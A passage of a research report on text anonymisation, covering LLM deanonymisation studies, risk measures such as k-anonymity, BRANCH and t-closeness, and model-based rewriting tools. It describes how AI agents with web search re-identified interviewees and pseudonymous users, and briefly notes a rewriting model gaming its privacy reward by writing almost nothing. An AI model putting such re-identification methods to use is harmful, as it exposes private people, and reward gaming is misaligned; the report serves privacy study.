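An intruder can respond by answering only in the clearest cases. Using the split Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attack could still find about 9% of matchable people with 90% precision. This estimate is fragile because, by their formula, the attack could give a wrong answer for no more than about one in a million of the targets without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such targets. They must therefore have seen no wrong answers among the 5,000 and treated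 the true rate as zero. If the true rate were one in 5,000, about 96% of the names the attack gave would be wrong.

The probability of a correct match also depends on the number of candidates. The evidence about the midwife multiplied the odds of a match by about 143,000. If she is on a list of 1,000 people, the odds for each person start at 1 to 999, and a woman who agrees on all three variables has a 99.3% probability of being the right person. That probability falls to 59% on a list of 100,000 people and 12% on a list of a million.

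The attack on Hacker News accounts lost accuracy more slowly. At 90% precision, its recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, roughly seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues fitted a trend to pools of 10 to 89,000 candidates and extended it to a million, which predicts a recall of 45%, but no one has tested a pool that large. Long posting histories contain far more than three details, so few strangers fit them all. One message about tablets and a late tram is much closer to the midwife's case because it contains only a few details.

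### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. The participants had not linked any accounts. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and often drew out more detail with follow-up questions.

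In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used AI tools with web search to look for the projects. She found that 24 of the scientists had mentioned published work, and she linked six of these interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

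Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists, including any who had talked about past research. Their agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, which is 27% of the scientists they tried to identify and 7% of all 125. They rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. The two studies chose their interviews differently, so the rise from six to nine does not measure progress in the models.

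Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, since Anthropic has not released the names. Li compared methods, timelines and team members by hand, and rejected one of the seven matches that the AI had rated as very high confidence. Such checks can catch a bad match, but two scientists in the same small field may fit the same description.

The matches could still hurt people because some scientists had doubted their technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers might forbid. In another part of the dataset, the interviewer had assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been warned against sharing identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

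Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checks. This rate is a better guide to the whole dataset than the results for scientists with publications, although it has the same problem of missing answers.

A model wrote 822 similar interviews based on the web pages of real people, which provided a test with known answers. The five best AI systems named 47% to 48% of these people. For the six strongest systems with web search, confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Only 18% to 45% of all the names they suggested were correct, but 89% to 97% of those they marked as high confidence were. An intruder could therefore use the system's own confidence as the threshold for accepting a name. All 822 people had announced who they were on a Reddit forum and had a page about them online, so the results do not apply to people who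 leave little trace on the web.

### Linking anonymous chats to an account

Some people send their messages to an AI provider through an intermediary that hides their name. The provider can try to link these messages to older conversations stored under the same person's account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations, including some from people who had no earlier account to find.

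Their attack compares whole conversations without first listing the writer's attributes. It linked at least one conversation to the right account for 50% to 75% of coding assistant users, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. In both groups, it also wrongly linked up to 10% of the people who had no earlier account.

The coding result covers only about 30 people with an earlier account, and programmers often return to the same project. The chatbot result is based on 500 to 1,500 such people and is closer to the case of the hospital worker. It is far better than guessing, which stayed at or below 1%, but a provider would find it hard to rely on. If 1,000 users had an earlier account and 1,000 did not, the attack would correctly link about 100 people and wrongly link up to 100 strangers.

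### A shortlist with a guarantee

The studies so far report how often a particular attack worked on a particular set of people. Someone about to release a document would rather know how far an intruder could narrow down the person it describes. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces a list of candidates guaranteed to contain the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

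A publisher first needs documents whose subjects it knows. Suppose it has 99 of them. It runs a simulated attack on each, which ranks the candidates from most to least likely, and notes the true person's position in the ranking. It then sorts the 99 positions from smallest to largest. With n documents and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the position numbered

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

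Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the publisher takes the 95th position. If that position is 20, the publisher lists the attacker's top 20 candidates for every new document. The guarantee follows because a new document's position is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 99, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no worse than the 95th. The main version of the method uses the attacker's probabilities instead of positions, so the list's length can vary between documents.

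The guarantee relies on three assumptions:

- The new documents must be of the same kind as the ones used to set the cut-off. When Huang and colleagues set it with ten known blog posts per author and then tested it with one, the lists contained the right author only 83.5% of the time.
- The intruder must use the attack that the publisher simulated, with the same outside knowledge.
- The right person must be among the candidates. If that fails 10% of the time, a 95% guarantee drops to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95).

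The length of the candidate list depended heavily on what the intruder already knew. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 1,268 court cases from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. The typical list contained all 1,268 candidates when the simulated intruder had only basic facts about each case, but only one when it had keywords from the cases. This was an easy test, since the keywords came from the same cases, but it shows how misleading an audit can be if it underestimates the intruder. The guarantee covers only the kind of intruder the publisher simulated, so a long list computed for an intruder with basic facts gives no assurance against one with keywords.

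The list of candidates also gets longer as the chosen probability rises. For versions of the cases with more identifying details removed, the typical list had one candidate at 90%, four at 95% and 19 at 99%.

The attacker's first guess can also be accurate when the list of candidates is long. In a test on 1,000 short biographies, the typical list had 264 candidates, but the attacker's first choice was right 36.2% of the time. The list has to be long enough to include people whom the attacker ranks badly, so its length does not mean that the candidates are equally likely. Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the length of the list is not the probability of identification. A publisher should therefore report the accuracy of the first guess as well as the length of the list.

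Huang and colleagues tested their method on court cases, biographies and blogs, but not on conversations with AI systems. A company that plans to release chat transcripts could adapt the method, because it often knows who wrote them and can build a list of candidates. Someone about to post the hospital message has no similar messages with known authors and no list of people who might have written it.

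## Counting how many people fit the description

A reader can estimate how many people might have written a message without having a list of them. If the hospital message fits 150 people in a city, a reader who knows nothing else about them has a 1-in-150 chance of picking the writer. Statistical agencies have long assessed survey files this way, and a method from 2025 uses a language model to make the same kind of estimate for ordinary text.

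### Uniqueness and the risk 1/F

Let F be the number of people in the population who match a record on its key variables. Suppose a survey file includes a female vet in her fifties from a certain district, and four women there fit that description. An intruder with a complete register finds all four names and has a 1-in-4 chance of choosing the right one. Hundepool and colleagues therefore define the risk of a record as 1/F. When F is 1, the person is unique in the population and the intruder can find their name in the register.

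Uniqueness is common when the key variables are detailed. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, cites an estimate that sex, date of birth and five-digit postcode single out 87% of the US population. This is plausible, because eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. If 10,000 residents of a postcode area were assigned to these combinations at random, about 84% would have one that nobody else in the area had.

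Adding up 1/F over all the records gives the number of correct matches an intruder can expect. For three records with F equal to 1, 4 and 20, the total is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.3. Most of the total comes from the one unique person, so agencies concentrate on finding such people.

### Estimating F from a sample

An agency that has surveyed only part of the population can count how many respondents share a combination of attributes, but it usually doesn't know F, the number of people in the whole population who share it. The only respondent with a particular combination may be the only person in the country with it, or one of thousands.

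Survey weights provide a rough answer. A weight is the number of people a respondent stands for, so in a survey of 1 person in 20 it is about 20. A lone respondent with that weight suggests that F is about 20 and the risk about 5%. But F could also be 1 or 2, and those small values carry very high risks. μ-ARGUS, a program that many agencies use to protect microdata, therefore averages 1/F over every value that F could take:

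risk = sum over h of (1/h) × P(F = h, given the number of respondents).

Under the program's assumptions about how F varies, the average for this respondent is about 16%, three times the rough figure.

This method's weakness is that it gives every lone respondent with the same weight the same 16% risk, whether she is a 40-year-old nurse or a 17-year-old widow. A log-linear model can give them different risks by estimating how common each combination of attributes is from how common the attributes are and how they are related. Few 17-year-olds are married, so the model predicts very few widows of that age. In a 1-in-20 survey, a lone respondent's risk is about 65% if the model predicts an average of one such person in the population, and about 0.5% if it predicts 200. The UK's Office for National Statistics has used such models when deciding what to release.

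Agencies can also look for records that stay unique when some of the variables are ignored. The widow may be the only person in the file with her age and marital status, even without considering her district or job. Hundepool and colleagues report that people like her are more likely to be unique in the population than people who are unique in the file only when every variable is combined.

### Threshold rules and k-anonymity

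A threshold rule is simpler. The agency picks a minimum number of people and treats any combination of attributes shared by fewer people as unsafe. Hundepool and colleagues describe a set of rules that includes such minimums, inspired by those of Statistics Netherlands.

| Type of file | What the agency checks | Minimum number of people in the population |
|---|---|---|
| For researchers | Each combination of a region, a very visible trait such as sex, and one other key variable | 100 |
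| For the public | Each value of a key variable | 200,000 |
| For the public | Each pair of values | 1,000 |

The agency sets the minimums far above 1 because a nosy neighbour may know enough to narrow a small group down to one person. In tables of business figures, the usual minimum is three firms per total. If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own turnover and learn the other's.

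k-anonymity is a threshold rule that counts records in the released file instead of people in the population. A file is k-anonymous if every record has the same key variables as at least k − 1 others. In the clinic file from the start of this report, the three night nurses share their age band, job and shift, and so do the two porters. The file is therefore 2-anonymous. Someone who knows that Tom the porter is in it has at best a 1-in-2 chance of picking his record. The agency can verify this by counting, without estimating anything.

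Researchers who study text instead use k for the statisticians' F, the number of people in a population who fit everything the text reveals.

### How BRANCH counts the people who fit a text

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, present a method called BRANCH that estimates k with a language model. For the hospital message, it would work roughly like this:

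1. The model finds the personal details in the text and keeps those for which population figures might exist. Here they are the hospital night work, the tram and the tablets. It would probably drop the fact that the tram was late.
2. It puts the details in order, from broad to specific, so that each step asks for a figure that someone is likely to have published. For example, the share of technology workers who are women is easier to find than the share of women who work in technology.
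3. It decides which earlier details affect each later one. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one detail to another means that the first changes the probability of the second.
4. It turns each probability into a question, such as "What percentage of the city's hospital night workers use trams?" If no single figure answers a question, the model can split it. People without a landlord, for instance, are those who own their home plus those who live with their parents.
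5. It answers the questions from what it learned in training. When it has little confidence in an answer, it asks a simpler question with fewer conditions.
6. A short program multiplies the answers.

For three details A, B and C in a population of n people, the full formula is

k = n × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A missing arrow in the network removes a condition from a term. If the tablets have nothing to do with trams, the last term becomes P(C given A), which is easier to look up.

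The message names no city, so suppose the writer posts it on the forum of a city with 1,000,000 residents. All figures below are invented.

| Question | Answer | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| How many people live in the city? | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| What share work hospital night shifts? | 1% | 10,000 |
| What share of those use trams? | 30% | 3,000 |
| What share of those take such tablets? | 5% | 150 |

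Here, 150 people fit the description, so k is 150. If each is equally likely to have written the message, the chance of picking the writer is 1/150, or about 0.7%.

This figure assumes an unusual reader, who knows the shifts, travel habits and tablets of everyone in the city but nothing else. A stranger cannot check who takes tablets, so could not get below 3,000 people even with a list of the hospital's night staff and how they travel. A colleague may do much better than 1 in 150. If the colleague remembers which line was late that day, and a tenth of the 150 use it, only 15 people are left. Zheng and colleagues similarly explain that a k of 1 means someone who knows the circumstances, such as a friend, could recognise the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

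### When details are not independent

Suppose the 30% in the table is the share of all residents who use trams. Applying it to hospital night workers assumes that working nights and using trams are independent, and this could be wrong in either direction:

- The hospital is on a tram line and has little parking, so 60% of its night staff come by tram. The true k is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 300.
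- Night shifts start and end when few trams run, so only 10% do. The true k is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50.

The calculation gives 150 in both cases, but it overstates the writer's exposure in the first and understates it by a factor of three in the second.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers*, which uses a simplified version of BRANCH, acknowledges that assuming independence often makes k too low and defends this as cautious. That defence is sound for details that tend to occur together. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the writer was autistic, and a model multiplied by 10%, the share of all people who have social anxiety, instead of about 50%, the share among autistic people. This mistake makes k five times too small, which exaggerates the risk. For details that seldom occur together, such as trams and night shifts in the second case, the same assumption makes k too high, which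 understates the risk.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the dependence between details matters by testing a version of BRANCH, running on GPT-4o, that treats all details as independent. The share of estimates within a factor of five of the reference value fell from 67.0% to 54.8%. The entire drop came from Reddit posts. Both versions scored 67.1% on chatbot conversations, though the test included only 40 of them.

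### How accurate the estimates are

The full dataset has 220 documents: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones and 40 conversations that users shared on the website ShareGPT. The researchers kept 106 for the final test, including all 40 conversations. The documents contain about four personal details on average.

Nobody knows how many people fit the description in a Reddit post, so human annotators produced the reference values. They drew a Bayesian network by hand, looked up each figure online and multiplied the figures together, which took about an hour per post. The results ranged from 1 person to 56 million.

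The researchers checked this procedure on 100 groups whose sizes appear in census or university records, such as the government workers in a city. The annotators estimated the sizes without using those records and were off by 22.2% on average. The census figures have an average margin of error of 24.8%, so the procedure works well for attributes that a census covers. The check provides weaker support for the reference values of posts that mention details such as two knee injuries, because no official count of those exists.

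The table shows how often three kinds of estimate came close to the reference values. Both automatic methods used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. In step-by-step prompting, the model estimates k by reasoning through the problem in a single answer. The human row comes from a second annotator, who worked on a tenth of the posts.

| Method | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 |
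|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 33.9% | 59.1% | 67.0% |
| BRANCH | 40.4% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Second human annotator | 51.4% | 78.8% | 85.7% |

BRANCH's advantage was largest on the hardest texts. When a text contained four or more details, BRANCH's estimate was within a factor of five 74.2% of the time, against 55.5% for step-by-step prompting. On the chatbot conversations, the figures were 73.4% and 48.1%. Step-by-step prompting also made some very large errors, such as estimating that 2.5 million people fitted a post that, according to the annotators, described a single person.

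A factor of five is a generous standard. If the true k is 150, any estimate from 30 to 750 counts as correct, and both of the tram errors above would also pass. Estimates within this range are probably good enough to warn someone that a post describes a handful of people rather than half a city, but they are too coarse to show whether deleting one word has doubled that person's k.

Zheng and colleagues found that only a third of BRANCH's wrong estimates came from bad figures. Nearly half came from questions that were too specific for anyone to answer well, and about a fifth from leaving out too many details. When o3-mini answered questions about single attributes, it was off by 16.6% on average. Even four errors of that size in the same direction would change k by a factor of only about 1.8 (1.166⁴).

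The dangerous error for a writer is greatly overestimating k, which BRANCH did by more than a factor of five in 12.2% of cases. Disagreement between repeated runs gives some warning that an estimate may be far off. When the researchers ran the GPT-4o version five times on each Reddit post, the average estimate was within a factor of five for 86% of the posts where the runs roughly agreed, and for 49% of the posts where the runs varied a lot.

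Accuracy in everyday use would probably be lower, because the researchers gave every method a list of the personal details that humans had found in each text. Without the list, GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scored 49.7%, down from 55.2%.

Another problem is that some details have no statistics. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* starts from 400 million English speakers when it has too little information to estimate a population, and k stays at 400 million if it cannot estimate any of the details either. A text describing an incident that everyone on a hospital ward remembers can therefore look very safe because it contains nothing a census would record.

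Zheng and colleagues imagine BRANCH working like a password strength meter, showing people their k before they post. They have not yet tested whether seeing k helps people make better decisions. It could easily mislead them, because k measures only how hard the writer is to find.

### Why a large k does not hide the illness

Suppose the writer's sister sees the hospital message on a shared computer. She knows who wrote it, so it makes no difference to her whether 150 or 150 million people fit the description. She learns that her sibling has started taking tablets and may suspect diabetes. The same is true of an AI provider that stores the message under the writer's account.

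A tool that tries to raise k may even remove the wrong words. If it deletes the hospital night shifts from the message, k rises from 150 to 15,000 (1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05). This makes the writer harder to find, but the sister still learns just as much about the tablets. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* uses k to reward a model for rewriting queries, and its method would reward this deletion.

Statisticians found the same problem with k-anonymity. The clinic file is 2-anonymous but still reveals that Marta has diabetes, because all three night nurses have it.

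This can happen by chance in any large file. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible illnesses. If the illnesses are equally common and unrelated to the key variables, the probability that all five people in a group have the same one is

3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/81.

About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then reveal the illness of everyone in them, or 740 people in all.

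Outside knowledge can have the same effect in a mixed group. In an invented example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, a hospital patient called Umeko belongs to a group in which two people have heart disease and two have a viral infection. Her pen-friend knows that Umeko is Japanese and that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so he concludes that she almost certainly has the infection.

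### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues would ideally compare what an intruder believes about someone's illness before and after seeing the file, but the publisher seldom knows those beliefs. They therefore propose ℓ-diversity, a rule the publisher can check. It requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, which in the simplest version means at least ℓ different values. An intruder then has to rule out all but one of them to be certain. The clinic file fails the rule even for ℓ = 2, because all the night nurses have diabetes.

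A group can contain different values and still reveal a lot about its members. In a file where 1% of people have a certain virus, a group in which half the people are infected passes the rule for ℓ = 2, because it contains both "infected" and "not infected". But learning that someone is in that group raises their estimated chance of having the virus from 1% to 50%. Similarly, if the three illnesses in a group are gastritis, a gastric ulcer and stomach cancer, an intruder cannot tell which one a person has but learns that something is wrong with their stomach.

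Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) proposed a stricter rule in *t-Closeness*. The distance between the mix of sensitive values in each group and the mix in the whole file may not exceed a limit t. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance can be the difference in percentages. The group with the virus is 49 points from the file as a whole, so it would fail for any t below 49 points. In effect, the rule limits the intruder's gain over a baseline, the rate in the whole file.

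In the clinic file, 60% of the staff have diabetes. The rate is 100% among the nurses, 40 points higher, and 0% among the porters, 60 points lower. The porters are a problem because the file reveals that they do not have diabetes. With so few records, the only way to meet a stricter limit is to merge everyone into one group, but then the file no longer shows any link between job and illness, which may be what a researcher wanted it for.

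### Why these rules need a group

Both rules hide a person among others who have different illnesses. They work if the intruder knows someone is in a group but not which record is theirs. But the writer's sister has only one record and knows whose it is. That record is a group of one, which has only one value and so can't be 2-diverse.

The 150 people who fit the message cannot serve as the group either. All of them take such tablets, because the tablets are part of the description. A city ten times as large would have 1,500 such people, and all of them would take the tablets too. Leaving the tablets out of the description gives a group of 3,000, of whom only 5% take them. That group is diverse, but it would protect the writer only from a reader who had not seen the remark about the tablets.

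A stranger still can't be certain what the tablets are for, and in this case something like t-closeness can be applied to a single message. In the earlier example, the remark raised a stranger's estimate of the probability that the writer has diabetes from 8% to 63%. This 55-point increase would exceed any strict limit. A privacy tool could calculate the change for each message before the user sends it.

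However, the tool could not offer the same assurance as an agency, which can count the illnesses in its file and verify that every group meets the limit. The tool would have to rely on a model's estimate of what a reader will conclude, and a reader who has seen the writer check their blood sugar will conclude something else. Zheng and colleagues chose k over ℓ-diversity and t-closeness partly because k can be estimated without a database of the people involved.

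The tool would also have fewer ways to fix a failure. An agency can merge two groups and leave the illness column unchanged, but a single message can't be merged with anything. The tool would have to change the words about the tablets, which would make the advice worse.

A company that releases a large set of transcripts has many records, so it could group the hospital workers from one city and check that their conversations point to a variety of illnesses. But the transcripts also mention trams, children, holidays and past jobs, and if all of these count as key variables, almost every transcript is in a group of its own. The company would have to remove or blur most of those details before it had any groups to check.

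## Removing and coarsening detail

Statistical agencies remove detail mainly by recoding, which makes every value in a column less specific, and by suppression, which blanks out single values. A reader can sometimes work out a blanked value from what is left, and this problem is solvable in a table of numbers but much harder to solve in text.

### Recoding, suppression and the row total

Global recoding merges categories throughout a file. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a female statistician in Urk, a small Dutch town. If too few women there share her job, the agency can merge "statistician" and "mathematician" into one category. To keep the column uniform, it has to merge them in every record, including those from Amsterdam, where the separate jobs were safe to publish. Top coding is a special case that merges all values above a limit, such as every age over 85.

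Local suppression blanks one value in one record. The agency could delete the statistician's job and keep everyone else's. If the Netherlands has enough female statisticians, it could delete her town instead. The agency can therefore look for the smallest set of deletions that protects everyone.

Hiding one number in a table is rarely enough to protect it if the table also gives totals. For example, a hospital might publish a table that counts its 200 night staff by job and by which of two illnesses they have, with no one having both, and hide the number of porters with diabetes because it is small.

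| Job | Diabetes | Asthma | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 9 | 14 | 77 | 100 |
| Porters | hidden | 6 | 33 | 40 |
| Cleaners | 5 | 8 | 47 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 28 | 157 | 200 |

Anyone can recover the hidden number by subtracting the other cells in its row from the row total (40 − 6 − 33 = 1), or by doing the same with its column (15 − 9 − 5 = 1). The hospital therefore has to hide other cells to protect the first, which statisticians call secondary suppression. Hiding the number of porters with asthma (six) prevents the subtraction along the row but not down the column.

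The hospital can solve this by hiding four cells, the counts of porters and cleaners with diabetes and with asthma. A reader can then work out that the two hidden numbers for porters add up to 7 and the two for diabetes add up to 6, but the number of porters with diabetes could be anything from 0 to 6. The hospital hides three harmless numbers to protect one, but it knows that nobody who has only this table can narrow that range further.

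### Cues that restore a deleted fact

Text can restore a deleted fact in the same way. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If a tool deletes the age of 25, a reader who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 and sees that the comment dates from 2023 can calculate it:

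2023 − 2007 + 9 = 25.

The tool has removed one of the two revealing phrases, so it would score about one half on a measure that counts phrases, even though it has not protected the writer's age at all.

Deleting names does even less for the hospital message, which contains none. A more careful tool might delete "with these new tablets", leaving "On nights at the hospital again, the tram was late, and I can't skip meals." Diabetes is still an obvious explanation for why this person can't skip meals. The remark about meals works like the row total, because a reader can combine it with general knowledge to guess at what the tool deleted.

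The hospital can check every sum in its table because it can list them all, which nobody can do for the facts about phones, medicines and trams that might connect one part of a message to another.

### One model infers, another edits

Staab and colleagues use a language model to search for these connections. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, starts with a text and a list of attributes to hide, and then repeats three steps:

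1. One model tries to infer each attribute from the text and explains its reasoning.
2. A second model reads the explanation and removes or generalises the words that gave the attribute away.
3. The first model tries again on the edited text.

In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex. The inferring model then relied on subtler features of the language, and the editor removed those too. After that, the model could no longer infer the writer's sex with any certainty. No one had to draw up a list of revealing words beforehand.

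Three rounds of rewriting reduced an attacking model's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%. The method also protected people better than Microsoft's Azure service, a commercial tool that detects and masks personal details such as names and places. The 50 participants in a study consistently preferred the language models' rewrites.

Like secondary suppression, the loop searches for and removes other details that would restore a hidden fact. But the hospital stops when it has proved that the hidden number could be anything from 0 to 6, while the loop stops when the inferring model produces no more guesses or after a fixed number of rounds. Neither of the loop's stopping conditions proves that the fact is protected, because another model or a person might still infer it.

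If the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it guarantees nothing, because the last guess may have been right. If the guesses run out, the loop has shown that one model, given one prompt, found no answer in the final text. It has not tested several other readers:

- A colleague who has seen the writer check their blood sugar needs fewer cues than the model did.
- A reader may be interested in an attribute that was not on the list.
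- Someone may have seen an earlier version. Each round uses only the current text, so the loop never tests what a comparison of two versions would reveal.
- A better model may notice a cue that the first one missed.

### TRACE

Yan and colleagues give the editor more precise instructions. Their method, TRACE, feeds the text to a small model, Llama 2, and records which words receive the most weight in its final layer just before it would answer a question about the attribute. The editor receives the top 10 or 30 words and a step-by-step explanation of the inference, with quoted evidence for each step.

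The table shows the percentage of attributes that different attackers inferred correctly when GPT-4o did the editing.

| Texts | Attacker | Unedited | Original loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| SynthPAI | Llama 2 (7B) | 44.9 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
| SynthPAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 | 43.9 | 34.7 |
| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |
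| Real Reddit comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 42.9 | 32.9 |

TRACE improved on the original loop in most of these tests, and a judging model rated its texts almost as useful as the original loop's (86.7% against 88.3%). The Reddit results are encouraging because real people wrote the comments, but going by the percentages, the test appears to have covered only about 70 attributes.

Editing lowered the attacker's accuracy far more for some attributes than for others. With a larger version of Llama 2 as the attacker, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.9% for location but only from 79.3% to 52.8% for sex. Random guessing would be right about half the time for sex, so 52.8% is close to full protection. Yan and colleagues, however, see the guesses an attacker can still make after editing as a weakness of the method. They add a suffix that makes some models refuse to answer, a defence that belongs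 with methods that add error.

In one of their examples, a man in Montreal had written fondly about the Bond films and Sean Connery, calling himself "a bloke". TRACE changed the films to "famous movies" and the bloke to "a person in a city", and the attacker changed its guess from male to female. This counts as a success in the test, although the comment has lost its topic and anyone who trusts the guess will be wrong about his gender.

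TRACE also has the original loop's stopping problem. It stops when the attacker's confidence falls below a threshold, when an edit leaves the text unchanged, or after five rounds. In the last two cases, the attacker's guess may still be correct.

### GRASP

The methods above usually send the private text to a large commercial model, which is itself a disclosure. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on the user's own computer. It first learned from examples of GPT-4o doing adversarial anonymisation. It then practised by writing eight versions of each text, which a frozen copy of the model scored as both attacker and judge:

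reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility.

The privacy score rises when the attacker makes fewer guesses and has less confidence in them. Without a minimum length, the model learned to raise this score by writing almost nothing. The researchers therefore rejected any version less than half or more than twice as long as the original, and any version whose utility fell below a set level.

GRASP was tested on 723 SynthPAI comments and on 500 harder texts, with personal information spread through the context. The attacker was GLM-5, a much stronger model than the one used in training. Each cell gives the percentage for the SynthPAI comments first, then for the harder texts.

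| Method | Attacker's accuracy | Utility | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 62.0 / 78.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Azure | 61.0 / 73.4 | 95.1 / 91.6 | 93.6 / 89.8 |
| Original loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 / 45.4 | 88.0 / 87.9 | 75.5 / 67.8 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0 / 37.9 | 81.5 / 78.0 | 60.9 / 48.3 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5 / 33.2 | 68.3 / 70.6 | 42.1 / 36.0 |

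GRASP hides the most, but its utility scores overstate the quality of its texts. Utility averages readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content. The most private versions of the ordinary texts score 98.2% on readability but only 42.1% on meaning. A reward that weights privacy nine times as heavily as utility is likely to produce this result.

The researchers compared how each method handled the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", written by someone with a low income. Azure removed nothing. The large commercial models changed "paycheck" to words like "income" but left the complaint intact. GRASP rewrote the comment as "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live", which hides the writer's income by making the remark about housing in general.

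Neither TRACE nor GRASP has been shown to hide an illness, because both were tested only on the same eight attributes, such as age, job and location. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that protecting health information would require new examples and retraining.

### Why counting removed phrases is misleading

Developers often test anonymisation tools by counting how many of the personal details marked in a text the tool has removed. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, compared this count with what a model could still infer. Their collection has 675 documents, consisting of court judgments and synthetic online posts. For each of the 1,712 people mentioned, annotators recorded the facts a reader could work out, such as age, nationality and job. The measure of protection is

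1 − (facts still inferable ÷ facts inferable from the original).

On the court judgments, a tool trained to find and mask personal details removed 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two thirds of the facts, so protection was 33%. In all 19 combinations of method and model, counting masked phrases gave a protection figure 10 to 61 percentage points higher than testing inference did.

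These protection figures include no baseline for guessing without the text, so some of the facts counted as "inferable" are lucky guesses. The 33% therefore overstates the leak, but subtracting those guesses would probably not eliminate a gap this large.

The documents also mention several people, while most tools aim to protect only one. Adversarial anonymisation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected 47.2% of the facts about the person who brought the court case, but only 36.2% of the facts about everyone mentioned. The pattern reversed on the short online posts, because removing the writer's details often removed other people's too. For instance, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" protects both spouses. If the hospital worker had mentioned a sister who takes the same tablets, a tool that checked only the writer's attributes could leave the sister exposed.

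### Asking a model for less detail

Language models can also recode details into broader categories. A user might tell an assistant to mention their country but not their city, much as an agency replaces towns with regions. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tested how reliably models follow such limits.

Researchers arranged places, ages, ethnicities and jobs in hierarchies, such as continent, country, state and city. They gave each of eleven models an invented person's profile, a task and a limit on how specific the answer could be. An answer broke the limit if a reader could infer something more specific than the limit allowed. For example, if the person is from San Francisco and the limit is the country, "from California" breaks the limit because it reveals the state.

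On average, the eleven models broke the limit in 10.0% of answers according to one judging model and 13.7% according to another. Individual models' rates ranged from 6.5% to 13.2% according to the first judge. The judges disagreed with human labels on about one answer in six, usually by one level of the hierarchy.

In 82% of the violations, the answer revealed the protected detail only through other facts. One model, told not to reveal anything about a special-education teacher's job, wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs". A search for the exact protected words missed 81.5% of the violations.

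When the models were allowed to name a person's country but nothing more specific, they broke the limit in 0.6% of answers. They broke limits on jobs more often, especially vaguer ones. When a profile gave a specific job, the models broke the limit in 15.7% of answers if they were allowed to name a group of similar roles, 24.6% if they were allowed to name only the broader field, and 35.6% if they were allowed to name only the sector. The sector limit is hard to keep because describing what someone does all day quickly reveals more than their sector.

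The task mattered even more. When told to reveal nothing about the person's job, models broke the rule in 0.2% of answers recommending productivity habits and in 68.7% of answers describing the person's professional background. A request to describe someone's professional background contradicts the rule, but models seldom pointed out the conflict. A request for medical advice creates a similar conflict if the user also wants to hide their illness, although Fujita and colleagues did not test health information.

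An agency that recodes a column of towns applies the same table of replacements to every record, so it can be sure that no towns remain in it. Instructing a model to coarsen detail doesn't give the same certainty, so someone has to check what each answer implies as well as what it says.

### How well people rewrite their own words

People who want to protect themselves without a tool have to find the cues themselves. *Beyond PII* tested whether they can, in a survey of 240 people in the United States. Each participant read four short SynthPAI comments and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer. They recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

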